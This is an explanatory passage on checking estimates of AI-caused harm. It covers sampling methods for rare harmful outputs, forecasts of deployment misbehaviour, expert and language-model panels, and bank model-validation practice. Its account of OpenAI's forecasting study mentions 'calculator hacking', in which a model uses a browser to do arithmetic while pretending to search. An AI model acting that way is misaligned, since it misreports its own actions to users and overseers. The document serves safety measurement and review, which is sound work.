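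Sampling on this scale takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from the altered model, and correct for the alteration by weighting each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For example, if the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten and the original would give it one time in 100,000, each occurrence counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful answer. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Without it, 500 samples with no harmful answers would show only that the probability is below about 0.6%.

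The method requires access to the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its behaviour, so an outside reviewer cannot use it on a closed system without the developer's help. A precise estimate for one request may also be a poor guide to similar ones. The chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes was just under one in a million, but it was 19% when the question was worded slightly differently.

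Angell and colleagues also predicted the highest risk among requests they had not yet measured. If *F* is the share of requests whose risk is at most *τ*, the chance that at least one of *n* new requests exceeds *τ* is 1 − *F*^*n*. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy because the team had made 25 rewordings of each request and divided them at random. Almost every original request therefore appeared in both the measured set and the new one.

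*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for estimating the probability of rare behaviour in stages, using only prompts and the model's answers. To study excessively long answers, a tester could find the 10% of prompts with the longest answers, generate variations whose answers are at least as long, and then find the 10% of those with the longest answers. If three such stages each keep 10%, and 20% of the final group exceeds the limit, the probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000. The method can work with as few as 200 answers. But the prompts come from a mathematical procedure, not from users, and the results change considerably with the procedure. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their probabilities as a common standard for comparing AI systems, not as estimates of how often users will see the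 behaviour.

### Extrapolating to more users

A developer may be able to test only a thousand requests before releasing a system that will receive millions. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how risky the worst of those millions will be. They measure the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each test request, take the ten highest values, and fit a straight line relating −log(−log *p*) to the logarithm of the number of requests. They then extend the line to the larger number of requests to get the forecast.

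This means that −log *p* shrinks by the same proportion with each tenfold increase in requests. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 typically has a one in a million chance of a harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance. The number of zeros drops by a third, from six to four. Another drop of a third gives about one in 460 for the riskiest request in 10,000, and the next gives about one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000.

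When Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about help with dangerous chemicals and biological agents were within a factor of ten of the measured value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts were too low. Forecasts this accurate are useful for deciding whether a problem needs attention, but a tenfold error in an input usually means a tenfold error in the expected harm. The test conditions were also favourable. The larger group of requests was never more than a thousand times the size of the smaller one, and most of the tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence instead of all harmful answers. Both groups also came from the same source, whereas real attackers change their requests when the first ones fail.

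In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), Williams and colleagues compared forecasts with what happened after release. To make the forecasts, they took users' conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed the model's last answer from each, and had the new model write a replacement. Another model then counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replacements. Across 60 forecasts for three releases, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and the median error was a factor of 1.5.

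A high correlation is easier to get when some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others, as they were here. A stricter test is whether the simulation is more accurate than assuming that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, it was more accurate in 11 of the 20 categories but not on average. Among the 11 categories whose rates had changed by at least half, it was more accurate in 8. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser to do arithmetic while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute this mainly to differences between the simulated software and the real product, which they expect they can fix.

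Outsiders can try the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error with WildChat was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. This is encouraging for outside review, but only someone with OpenAI's private data could calculate those errors, so outsiders can't check whether their own forecasts were right.

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

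For even rarer failures, Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability from a system's internal structure, without having to find an input that makes it fail. Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01^20, or 10^−40. But if a common cause activates all 20 together, the probability could be as high as 1%, so the estimate depends almost entirely on whether the features are independent. When Alignment Research Center described the idea, its methods had not yet done better than importance sampling.

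All of these methods measure how an AI system behaves, not how many people would misuse it or how often they would succeed.

### Testing experts on questions with known answers

A reviewer who can't test an estimate may still be able to test the person who made it. The best-known method is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed and described in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991). Each expert answers the study's main questions and also a set of test questions from the same field, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. In a study of ransomware, one of the test questions might ask for the average ransom in a survey that has not yet been published.

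For each question, the expert gives a value that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a value it has a 50% chance of falling below, and one it has a 95% chance of falling below. These three values create four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If *N* is the number of known questions, *pᵢ* are these expected shares and *sᵢ* are the actual ones, the calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. For a reasonably large *N*, this is approximately

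*C* = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ*/*pᵢ*)),

where χ²₃ is a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom. With 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert would expect two answers outside their ranges. If four fall outside, two on each side, and the rest are evenly divided, the score is 0.62. If eight fall outside in the same balanced way, it is 0.006.

An expert could get a good calibration score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. Cooke therefore adds an information score, which is the relative entropy between the expert's distribution and a flat one, averaged over the questions. If the possible answers run from 0 to 1, an expert who answers 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7 gets an information score of 0.24, and one who answers 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 gets 1.15.

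An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. If the expert with a calibration score of 0.62 always gives ranges like the wider one, and the expert with 0.006 always gives ranges like the narrower one, the first gets about 96% of the weight. In Cooke's method, experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff can also get no weight. The cutoff is the one that gives the combined distribution the best score.

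The method chooses weights that do well on the known questions, so good results on those questions prove little. Researchers therefore use cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the questions and testing them on the rest. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, left out one question at a time and in 2008 reported no convincing advantage over giving every expert the same weight. Cooke objected that this procedure is biased. Leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight for the test on that question.

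Abigail Colson and Cooke later examined 33 studies in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (2017), using 80% of the questions to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights had the better combined score in 26 studies because their distributions were about twice as informative. Equal weights were better calibrated on the test questions, so for a risk model in which rare, severe outcomes matter most, a reviewer could reasonably prefer the wider distributions from equal weights.

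Cross-validation still tests known questions against other known questions. Supporters argue that overconfidence is a habit, so someone whose ranges for last year's ransom payments were too narrow will probably make the same mistake about next year's. Critics reply that the known questions concern things people have already measured, while the important questions usually concern things nobody can measure. An expert with a good memory for industry reports might score well without understanding how AI will change crime. The dispute is hard to settle because the answers to the important questions rarely become known. Even so, a bad score is a good reason to distrust an expert's ranges, and is stronger evidence than a good score would be for trusting them.

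SaferAI's simulation gave its nine experts equal weight, but *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* found that their stated confidence varied widely. Testing the experts on questions with known answers could have shown whose confidence was justified.

### Testing panels of language models

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) apply similar reasoning to language models that act as experts. In a Delphi study, experts answer separately, read an anonymous summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. Like SaferAI, Lorenz and Fritz use one language model to play five fictional experts.

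Their main test used three cybersecurity benchmarks: BountyBench and Cybench, which SaferAI had also used, and CyberGym, in which AI agents try to exploit known software flaws. They hid one agent's score, showed the panel the other scores with descriptions of the agents, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. For this test, the panel gave only one round of answers.

| | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
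|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the true scores (GPT-5.1 / Claude Opus 4.1) | 0.97 / 0.95 | 0.97 / 0.98 | 0.91 / 0.93 |
| Mean error in percentage points (same models) | 5.7 / 6.1 | 4.5 / 4.9 | 5.6 / 4.9 |
| Mean error from averaging the other agents' scores | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |
| Average correlation within each type of task | 0.71 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| The same, with agents and benchmark made anonymous | 0.30 | −0.22 | −0.40 |

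The panels did much better than simple averaging, and memory doesn't seem to explain it. When Lorenz and Fritz asked the two models to recall the Cybench scores without seeing the others, the errors were about three to four times as large. The BountyBench correlation is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmark covers finding, exploiting and repairing flaws, and agents are far worse at finding them than at repairing them. Guessing the average for each type of task would alone give a correlation of 0.79. Within each type, the panels' correlation was 0.71.

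For the last row of the table, Lorenz and Fritz removed evidence to test whether the panels had been using it. Most of the accuracy came from knowing which AI agents were involved, and a description of the benchmark alone made little difference. The anonymous panels' correlations are negative because a panel with nothing else to go on will guess near the average of the scores it can see. Hiding a high score lowers that average, so the guesses tend to be lowest when the true answer is highest.

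The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. The true score fell within their stated ranges in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz asked for plausible ranges without specifying a probability, and they warn against reading the ranges as confidence intervals. If a model builder treated them as 90% ranges, the true score would fall outside them two to six times as often as it should.

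Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three studies that had used human experts, including SaferAI's ransomware study. Most of the language models' probabilities were similar to the human experts', but their estimates of the average ransom were far lower. According to the experts' information sheet, 30% of victims pay, and their average payment is $550,000. The human experts started from $550,000. Four of the five fictional experts in each panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The wording allowed either reading. When Lorenz and Fritz asked explicitly about victims who pay, every fictional expert started within 6% of $550,000.

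If the risk model already includes the chance that a victim pays, using $165,000 would count that chance twice and make the expected ransom about 70% too low. In one panel, group discussion made the problem worse. Only one of the experts played by Claude Opus 4.1 had used the intended reading, and it cut its estimate from $575,000 to $275,000 after seeing that the others were much lower. The panel's written reasons did not mention the $165,000 figure. Lorenz and Fritz found it in the longer record of the language model's reasoning, so a reviewer would need to see that record.

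Other disagreements had no such explanation. For an AI system that could solve the hardest benchmark task in the study, the human experts estimated that 30 criminal groups would make 400 attempts each, or 12,000 attacks a year. The estimates from GPT-5.1's panel were 27 groups and 310 attempts each, or about 8,400 attacks a year, while those from Claude Opus 4.1's panel were 175 groups and 900 attempts each, or 157,500. The written reasons from both language models included the same limits on growth, such as law enforcement and a shortage of victims, so they do not explain why Claude's total was almost 19 times GPT-5.1's.

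### Does predicting benchmark scores resemble predicting attacks?

Predicting benchmark scores partly resembles estimating how much an AI system would help a criminal, because both require knowing how capable the system is compared with others. The benchmark tests show that language models know a good deal about this. But the panel also saw up to 22 other agents' scores on the same test, so its task was mostly to place one more agent among them. There is no comparable list of criminal groups with their AI systems and success rates.

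The panels also did worst when the task was most like forecasting. Their largest deviation on CyberGym came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen, and AI risk models usually need estimates for that situation. A benchmark's tasks also stay the same while companies improve their defences and criminals choose new targets. Benchmark scores don't measure the numbers of attackers and attempts, on which the panels disagreed most.

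The tests are therefore decent evidence that language models can judge the relative ability of AI systems from a good briefing, but weak evidence that they can predict crime. A more direct test would use Cooke's approach with questions about crime. A reviewer could ask the panel to predict next year's average ransom, the share of victims who pay, and the number of active ransomware groups, then compare its ranges with the published figures. These figures have gaps, but they are much closer to the risk model's inputs than benchmark scores are.

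### Checks that need no outcomes

Some errors can be found before any event occurs, because the estimates contradict each other. A simple check is to ask an expert for the overall probability as well as the probability of each step. In the four-step attack model, the step probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5 imply that 5% of attacks succeed, provided that each is conditional on the earlier steps. If the same expert, asked separately, says that 15% succeed, at least one of the five answers must be wrong.

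The same check applies to a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a small part of a safety case about cyberattacks, in which seven components all had to hold. They found that 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each component. If the components were independent, a developer who claimed 95% for both the conclusion and each component would be contradicting itself, since 0.95^7 is only about 70%. The claims could be consistent only if the components were likely to fail together, and a reviewer could ask the developer to show why they would be. Barrett and colleagues point out that outsiders find it hard to trust a developer's probabilities when they cannot reproduce them, but a reviewer can make this check without reproducing them.

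Reviewers can also check whether estimates move in a sensible direction. SaferAI, for example, noticed that some of its language model's estimates fell as the AI system became more capable. However, consistent estimates can still be wrong. If an expert gives half the true probability at each of four steps, the estimates will be consistent with each other, but the overall probability will be 16 times too low.

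A reviewer can compare an expert's probability with a reference class, meaning a group of similar past cases. Suppose an expert gives a 60% chance that successful ransomware attacks will double next year because of AI. The reviewer could look up how often they doubled in the past. If they never doubled in ten years, the zero-event formula gives a 95% upper bound of 26% on the yearly probability, assuming the years are independent. The expert would then have to explain why next year is different. If the explanation is a powerful new AI system, the reviewer could look only at years in which criminals got an important new tool. But there might be just two of those, and two years without a doubling would give a bound of 78%, which is consistent with the expert's 60%. A narrower class is more relevant but has less data, and no formula determines which class to use.

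Finally, a reviewer can repeat the elicitation with a different panel. Language models make this easier. A human Delphi study with three rounds typically takes three to four months, while all the runs Lorenz and Fritz report cost about $530. But new fictional experts played by the same language model are not an independent panel. In the ransomware study, different experts played by one model initially differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same expert played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the group discussion, the difference between experts fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. A reviewer should therefore change the language model, and should keep the answers from before the discussion because the discussion removes much of the visible disagreement without necessarily making anyone more accurate. Even two different models may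 not be fully independent, since they may have learned from the same reports.

Human panels can differ by more. In an earlier study that Lorenz and Fritz repeated, two panels of cybersecurity experts estimated how likely criminals were to develop working malware with help from AI. Their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one panel consistently lower. If a second panel put the probability of each of the four steps in the attack model 16.6 points lower, the expected loss would drop from $100 million to about $17 million. The reviewer would then know that the choice of experts alone could change the result almost sixfold, though not which panel was closer to the truth.

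## How do banks validate their risk models, and would the same tests work for AI?

Banks have a great advantage over anyone who estimates harm from AI, because they soon learn how much they gained or lost. They rely heavily on these results for model validation, the formal checking of a model before and during its use. In the United States, banks long followed SR 11-7, guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. In April 2026 those two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the new text reflects fifteen years of experience and advances in modelling.

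Under SR 26-2, validators examine a model's conceptual soundness, compare its outputs with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. The agencies also want "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who can get the model changed. A reviewer of an AI risk estimate could adopt some of these practices at once, but those that need a steady supply of outcomes are much harder to apply to AI.

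### The scope of the new guidance

SR 26-2 is not binding. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) says supervisors will not criticise banks for departing from it, although the agencies can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell describes the new approach as more flexible, with a narrower definition of "model". Simple arithmetic in a spreadsheet no longer counts as a model, so a bank could multiply the four chances in the attack example and leave the result out of its model reviews. Reviewers of AI risk estimates should not copy this exemption, because the multiplication assumes the chances are independent, and that assumption can make the answer wrong by a factor of two.

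The guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which takes actions, because the agencies consider both new and rapidly changing. The exclusion concerns tools that a bank uses, such as a chatbot that answers customers or an agent that makes payments. A simulation of crimes committed with AI is an ordinary statistical model, so the logic of validating it is the same as for a model of loan defaults. The exclusion would matter if the builder used a language model to supply the inputs, as SaferAI did for eight of its nine cyberattack models. A validator would then have to examine the language model as well as the simulation.

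In April the agencies promised to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. The OCC would normally announce such a joint request, but neither its *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which runs to December 2, nor its *2026 News Releases* (2026), which runs to December 4, lists one. In November the OCC did publish a framework for its examiners on banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that it sets no requirements. It suggests that banks adapt their model reviews to systems that change quickly, give varying answers, or come from suppliers who update them continuously.

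British and Canadian rules on model risk do not exempt AI. Since May 2024, the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied five principles of model risk management to banks that use their own models to calculate capital. Canada's revised guideline, E-23, takes effect in May 2027, covers insurers as well as banks, and includes AI and machine learning in its definition of a model. Both supervisors expect firms to follow their rules, whereas the US agencies have promised not to criticise firms that don't follow theirs. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes international approaches as increasingly divergent. None of these rules requires an AI developer to validate an estimate of the harm its systems may do to the public.

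### Reviewing the reasoning

Validators judge a model's conceptual soundness by examining its design, assumptions and choice of data, the judgements behind them, and the tests its builders ran. They can do this before any outcomes are known, so this practice transfers to AI more easily than any other. For example, a validator reading SaferAI's ransomware model could have asked why it used two different chances of success.

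The review is weaker when there is little theory to compare the model with. A validator of an option-pricing model can draw on decades of financial theory, but no established theory connects an AI system's score on hacking puzzles to the size of a ransom. The Federal Reserve accepts that examining the theory is less practical for some models, and suggests alternatives such as comparing them with other models. For AI, that comparison helps only if the other models rely on different data and assumptions.

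Banks keep an inventory of their models, partly to see which ones share data or assumptions. Suppose nine models predict equal losses and each has an independent error of about 30%. The errors partly cancel, and the total is off by about 10%. If all nine have the same error, the total is off by 30%. SaferAI's nine models use the same two benchmarks to represent AI capability, so a mistake in linking benchmark scores to crime could bias all nine in the same direction. An inventory of AI risk models should record these shared inputs, along with the AI system each model describes, the date of the experts' judgements, and the decisions that depend on the result.

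Documentation standards matter most to outsiders. SR 11-7 called for enough detail that people unfamiliar with a model could understand how it works, its limitations and its main assumptions. SR 26-2 notes only that adequate documentation helps with continuity and with tracking recommendations. The older standard is better for AI risk estimates, because outside reviewers are unfamiliar with the model and often can't ask the person who built it.

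Under SR 26-2, a bank can also match its validation effort to a model's materiality, which depends on the model's purpose and how much of the bank's business it affects. An AI developer should instead measure materiality by the possible harm to everyone, because a model of AI-assisted attacks on hospitals might affect little of the developer's revenue and still deserve the most thorough review.

### Challenge by people who can force a change

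The Federal Reserve says effective challenge requires reviewers with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The 2011 version of the guidance put more emphasis on incentives, stating that challenge is stronger when reviewers are separate from the model's developers and when pay and company culture support them. It also called for validators to have explicit authority to challenge developers and to take their findings to senior managers.

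Each condition is harder to meet for AI. Few people understand both AI systems and the crimes or accidents in question, and SaferAI had only one outside expert review each of its baseline models. The people who know most about an AI system usually work for its developer, and outsiders may depend on the developer for access or pay. Standing is perhaps the hardest condition to meet. SaferAI usually accepted its reviewers' changes, but did so voluntarily. If a developer rejects an objection to its own estimate, a reviewer without formal authority can do little except publish the objection, and a confidentiality agreement may prevent that.

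AI Frontiers' *AI Risk Management Can Learn a Lot From Other Industries* (2025) recommends that AI developers follow other industries in using both internal and external auditors. An internal team can see confidential data and question the engineers every day, while an external team has less reason to protect the company. Using both would make audits more independent, but the auditors would still need a rule requiring the developer to respond to their findings. For example, a developer could commit in advance not to cite a risk estimate in a release decision until it had answered every serious objection in writing.

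### Inputs bought from someone else

Banks often buy data, parameter values or whole models from suppliers who keep the code, data or method secret. The agencies still want banks to validate these products by learning what they can about the design and development data, and by comparing the products' results with actual outcomes. This is the closest bank guidance comes to addressing an AI developer that supplies a probability without showing where it came from.

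A bank can sometimes reject an estimate it bought without knowing how the supplier produced it. Suppose a supplier estimates that 2% of one type of loan will default in a year. The bank has 5,000 such loans, so it expects about 100 defaults, but 150 borrowers default. If the defaults are independent, that is about five standard deviations above the expected number, so the estimate is almost certainly wrong for this bank's customers. If the borrowers all depend on one local industry, the evidence is weaker, because one bad year for that industry could explain the excess.

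The same approach works for some AI inputs. Suppose a developer estimates that its safeguards have a 99% chance of blocking a harmful request, but keeps its tests secret. A reviewer who sends 500 such requests should see about five get through. If 20 do, the reviewer can reject the estimate for requests of that kind, because if it were correct, that many failures would occur less than one time in a million. The developer might reply that its estimate describes ordinary users' requests and that the reviewer's were unusually clever. The two sides would then at least know that they disagree about what the input means.

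Outsiders can't test a secret estimate of how many criminals will use an AI system by sending requests, because there is nothing to send them to. For such an input, the reviewer needs either to see the reasoning and data or to replace the developer's number with a range that public evidence supports. Banks' freedom to rely on suppliers may also change, since the agencies proposed new guidance on third-party risk in September 2026 and extended the comment period in November.

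### Counting the days when losses exceed the limit

Outcomes analysis is the part of validation that compares a model's outputs with what happened. The Federal Reserve considers it especially useful when a model depends heavily on expert judgement, because the outcomes show how good that judgement was. It is harder to do for AI risk models, which depend more on expert judgement than most bank models do but have far fewer outcomes to compare with.

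The best-known form of outcomes analysis is backtesting, which compares a model's past forecasts with the results. Banks forecast a daily loss limit, called value at risk, that they expect to exceed on one day in a hundred. Over 250 trading days, or about a year, losses should breach a correct 99% limit 2.5 times on average. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, sorts models into three zones by their number of breaches: green for up to four, yellow for five to nine, and red for ten or more. Banks in the yellow zone usually have to hold more capital, and in the red zone supervisors presume the model is faulty.

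If *p* is the true chance of a breach and the days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* breaches is

P(*k*) = C(250, *k*) *p*^*k* (1 − *p*)^(250 − *k*),

where C(250, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* days out of 250. Adding these probabilities shows how often a model lands in each zone.

| Share of days on which the loss really stays within the limit | Expected breaches | Green (0–4) | Yellow (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
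|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99%, as intended | 2.5 | 89% | 11% | 0.02% |
| 98% | 5 | 44% | 53% | 3% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 13% | 65% | 22% |

A model whose limit is breached twice as often as it should be still has a 44% chance of a green result. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve around zero, such a limit is only about 12% too low, so the error may be tolerable. A bank would need roughly six years of daily results to tell a limit that holds on 98% of days from one that holds on 99%, with about a 5% chance of error in either direction. Basel's count also ignores the size of each breach, so a loss one dollar above the limit counts the same as one that destroys the bank.

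For most AI risk models, this test would take longer than a career. If a model sets a 99% limit on the yearly loss from AI-assisted ransomware, collecting 250 observations would take 250 years. A reviewer could instead ask for a range that should contain each year's loss 90% of the time, and reject the model if the loss falls outside it at least twice in five years. A correct model would fail about 8% of the time, and a badly overconfident one, whose ranges contain the actual loss only half the time, would pass about 19% of the time. This shorter test is useful for detecting gross overconfidence, but after five years the AI systems in the original forecast would be long obsolete.

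Splitting the total into smaller pieces gives more observations, though less information than it may seem. Suppose a reviewer compares monthly forecasts for 20 industries with reported losses, which gives 240 observations a year. A new AI tool or a police operation could affect all the industries at once. If breaches in any two industries in the same month have a correlation of 0.5, each month's 20 observations carry about as much information on the breach rate as

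20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 1.9

independent ones. Even if the months are independent of each other, the whole year is then worth about 23 observations instead of 240.

The best replacement is probably to backtest the inputs instead of the total harm, by asking the experts questions about crime whose answers will soon be published, as in Cooke's method. Suppose the experts make 40 independent forecasts, each a 90% range, and the reviewer rejects the panel if eight or more ranges miss the true value. The reviewer would wrongly reject about 4% of well-calibrated panels and wrongly accept about 6% of panels whose ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time. Forecasts about a single year's crime would not be fully independent, so the reviewer should spread them over different subjects and dates.

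Basel rules require banks to compare their forecasts with both their actual results and the results they would have had if nobody had traded during the day. The second comparison prevents a trader's quick reaction from hiding a bad forecast. An AI risk model needs a similar correction, because governments and companies may respond to an alarming estimate by improving their defences. If losses then stay low, the forecast may have been wrong, or the improved defences may have prevented the harm. A bank can use recorded prices to calculate what an unchanged portfolio would have earned, but nobody has a record of the attacks that would have succeeded against unchanged defences.

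### Putting the market's actual moves into the risk model

A backtest doesn't show why a limit failed. The bank may have forecast market moves badly, or its risk model may have converted them into losses badly. Profit-and-loss attribution tests only the conversion. A trading desk has a full pricing model, which values every contract in detail, and a simpler risk model that is fast enough to run on thousands of possible market moves. At the end of each day, the bank puts that day's market moves into both models and compares the resulting gains or losses.

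Suppose a desk has sold options. When the market rises by *m* percent, the full pricing model puts the desk's gain at 100*m* − 20*m*² thousand dollars, but the risk model omits the second term. If the market falls by 3%, the full model gives a loss of $480,000 and the risk model a loss of $300,000. Both models use the actual fall, so the difference comes from a structural error in the risk model, the missing term, rather than a poor forecast of the market.

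Basel's rules use two measures to compare the daily gains and losses from two models over 250 days. The first is the rank correlation, which is high if both models put the days in nearly the same order from worst to best. The second is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance. For every level of gain or loss, the bank compares the share of days that each model places below it, and the distance is the largest difference between the two shares. A desk passes if the correlation is above 0.80 and the distance is below 0.09. It fails if the correlation is below 0.70 or the distance is above 0.12, and otherwise falls in a middle zone.

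If daily market moves follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1%, the options desk has an almost perfect rank correlation, but its distance is about 0.11, which puts it in the middle zone. A bank that checked only the correlation would approve a risk model that understates the loss from a 3% fall by more than a third.

The test shows whether the risk model agrees with the full pricing model, but not whether the full pricing model is right. Banks have some reason to trust the full pricing model because they can compare its values with the prices at which others trade the same contracts. The test also requires the two models to use matching data. If they use prices from different times of day, they can disagree even when the risk model's structure is sound.

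AI risk has no equivalent of the full pricing model. A builder could write a more detailed simulation, with separate groups of attackers and every route into a network. Comparing its results with the simple model's for the same inputs would show how much the simplification matters. But the detailed simulation would contain many more guesses, and the builder would have no market prices to correct them with.

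Experiments could supply a better reference for part of the model. A reviewer could recruit security testers, give them the AI system, and randomly split them into two groups. Testers in one group would attempt single steps from a prepared starting point, such as a computer on which they already had ordinary user rights. Those in the other would attempt complete attacks on copies of a company's network. Suppose the first group's pass rates on the four steps of an attack are 0.5, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.5. If the steps are independent, 200 complete attacks should produce about 10 successes, but with the mixture of skill described earlier, they should produce about 20. A reviewer who used 15 successes as the cutoff between these two explanations would choose the wrong one only about one time in ten.

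Like profit-and-loss attribution, this experiment tests how the model combines its inputs without needing a forecast of next year's crime. It would be expensive, and hired testers may differ from criminals in skill, patience and fear of arrest. It also doesn't test the number of attackers or the size of ransoms.

### When the thing being measured keeps changing

Validation continues after a bank starts to use a model. The Federal Reserve wants banks to check whether changes in products, customers, data or markets have made a model less reliable, and to adjust or rebuild it if necessary. This practice would also work well for AI, but a yearly review would be too slow, given how quickly Cybench scores rose. A builder should instead choose events that trigger a review, such as the release of a much more capable system, a near-perfect score on a benchmark that feeds the model, or a new criminal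 method.

Risk models are harder to test against outcomes in AI than in trading. A trading desk may hold similar contracts under similar rules all year, so fast trading gives a bank many observations of a fairly stable process. In AI, every major release makes earlier observations less relevant. By the time a reviewer has collected enough outcomes to test a risk model, the model may describe a system that few people still use. This weakens the comparison in AI Frontiers, which argues that AI can learn from finance because both involve rapidly changing risks, and notes that a trading firm can lose millions in seconds.

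Attackers also respond to what defenders do. Suppose the attack model is right and predicts 50 successes per 1,000 attacks. Companies use it to choose a defence that halves the chance of gaining administrator rights from 0.4 to 0.2, and the model then predicts 25 successes. But 5% of attackers respond by buying administrator rights from an insider, which lets them skip the first two steps. These attackers succeed 25% of the time, which adds 12.5 successes. Everyone else adds 23.75, so the true total is about 36. Even a perfect backtest before the change would not have revealed this error, because attackers had no reason to use insiders then.

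Banks face adversaries too, especially in fraud, but customers report many frauds soon after they happen, so a bank can notice a new method and update its model. A reviewer of an AI risk model could imitate this by asking a separate team to play the attacker and look for the easiest way around each proposed defence. The team could find a pathway that the model had left out, although its findings would not supply a probability.

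### Who pays when the model is wrong?

SR 26-2 defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. If a trading model understates risk, the bank's shareholders usually absorb the first losses, so the bank has some incentive to want an accurate model. That incentive isn't always strong enough, because a lower risk estimate can also reduce the capital the bank must hold, and banks have misreported inputs.

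The incentive is much weaker for an AI developer whose model estimates harm to strangers. AI Frontiers gives the example of a terrorist who uses an AI system to develop a biological weapon, which harms society rather than the developer. It recommends environmental risk assessment as a guide to such cases. Validation therefore can't rely on internal review as much as it does in a bank. Someone who represents the people at risk, such as a public regulator, needs access to the model and the power to reject it. Legal liability could restore part of the developer's incentive, but a company can't pay damages that exceed its assets.

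### Is a good process worth having without outcomes?

There is still a strong case for adopting banks' procedures. Independent review, full documentation, an inventory and persistent questioning of assumptions all cost little compared with developing an advanced AI system. They can also find real mistakes without any data on outcomes, as the inconsistencies in SaferAI's published working show. Going without a model is also risky. *American Banker*'s opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* describes SR 11-7 as a defence against bad models and credits SR 26-2 with recognising the risk of not using models. A developer that releases a system without a risk model still makes a judgement about its risk, but nobody can examine the assumptions behind that judgement.

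The objection is that people may read "validated" as "accurate". Suppose half of 100 AI risk models have a serious error in their inputs, and reviewers who study the documents reject 40% of the flawed models and none of the sound ones. They would approve 50 sound models and 30 flawed ones, so about 38% of the approved models would be seriously wrong. If the reviewers could also run Basel's backtest, and the flawed models had limits that covered 98% of days instead of 99%, about 45 sound models and 13 flawed ones would get a green result. The backtest is a rather weak test of outcomes, but it would remove more than half of the flawed models that passed the document review and cut the share of flawed models to 23%.

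The objection is most serious when a good process makes people more confident without finding anything. A committee could meet regularly, record every assumption, and approve a probability that nobody can test. A minister who sees the signed validation report might then accept a risk they would have refused if they had known the key number was one expert's guess.

A validator can reduce this danger by reporting the evidence for each important input separately. In the attack example, the validator might report that reviewers tested the chance of gaining administrator rights against 200 recorded attacks, that two independent teams estimated the damage per attack, and that the number of groups is based on a single judgement that nobody has checked against outcomes. If the decision depends mainly on the number of groups, the validator should not approve the whole model, even if its documentation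 is good.

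## What happened when regulators relied on probabilities that banks supplied?

Under Basel II, a set of international standards that European banks began to apply in 2007, a large bank could use its own risk models to calculate how much capital it had to hold. Capital is shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. It usually costs banks more than borrowing, so a bank that reported a lower risk saved money. An AI developer would have a similar incentive to report a low risk if it could release a system only when its own estimate was low enough.

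Banks needed supervisors' approval before they could use these models. Even so, regulators later abandoned one kind because they could not compare the results. For two other kinds, researchers found that banks tended to report less risk when they had more to gain from doing so.

### A loss that comes once in a thousand years

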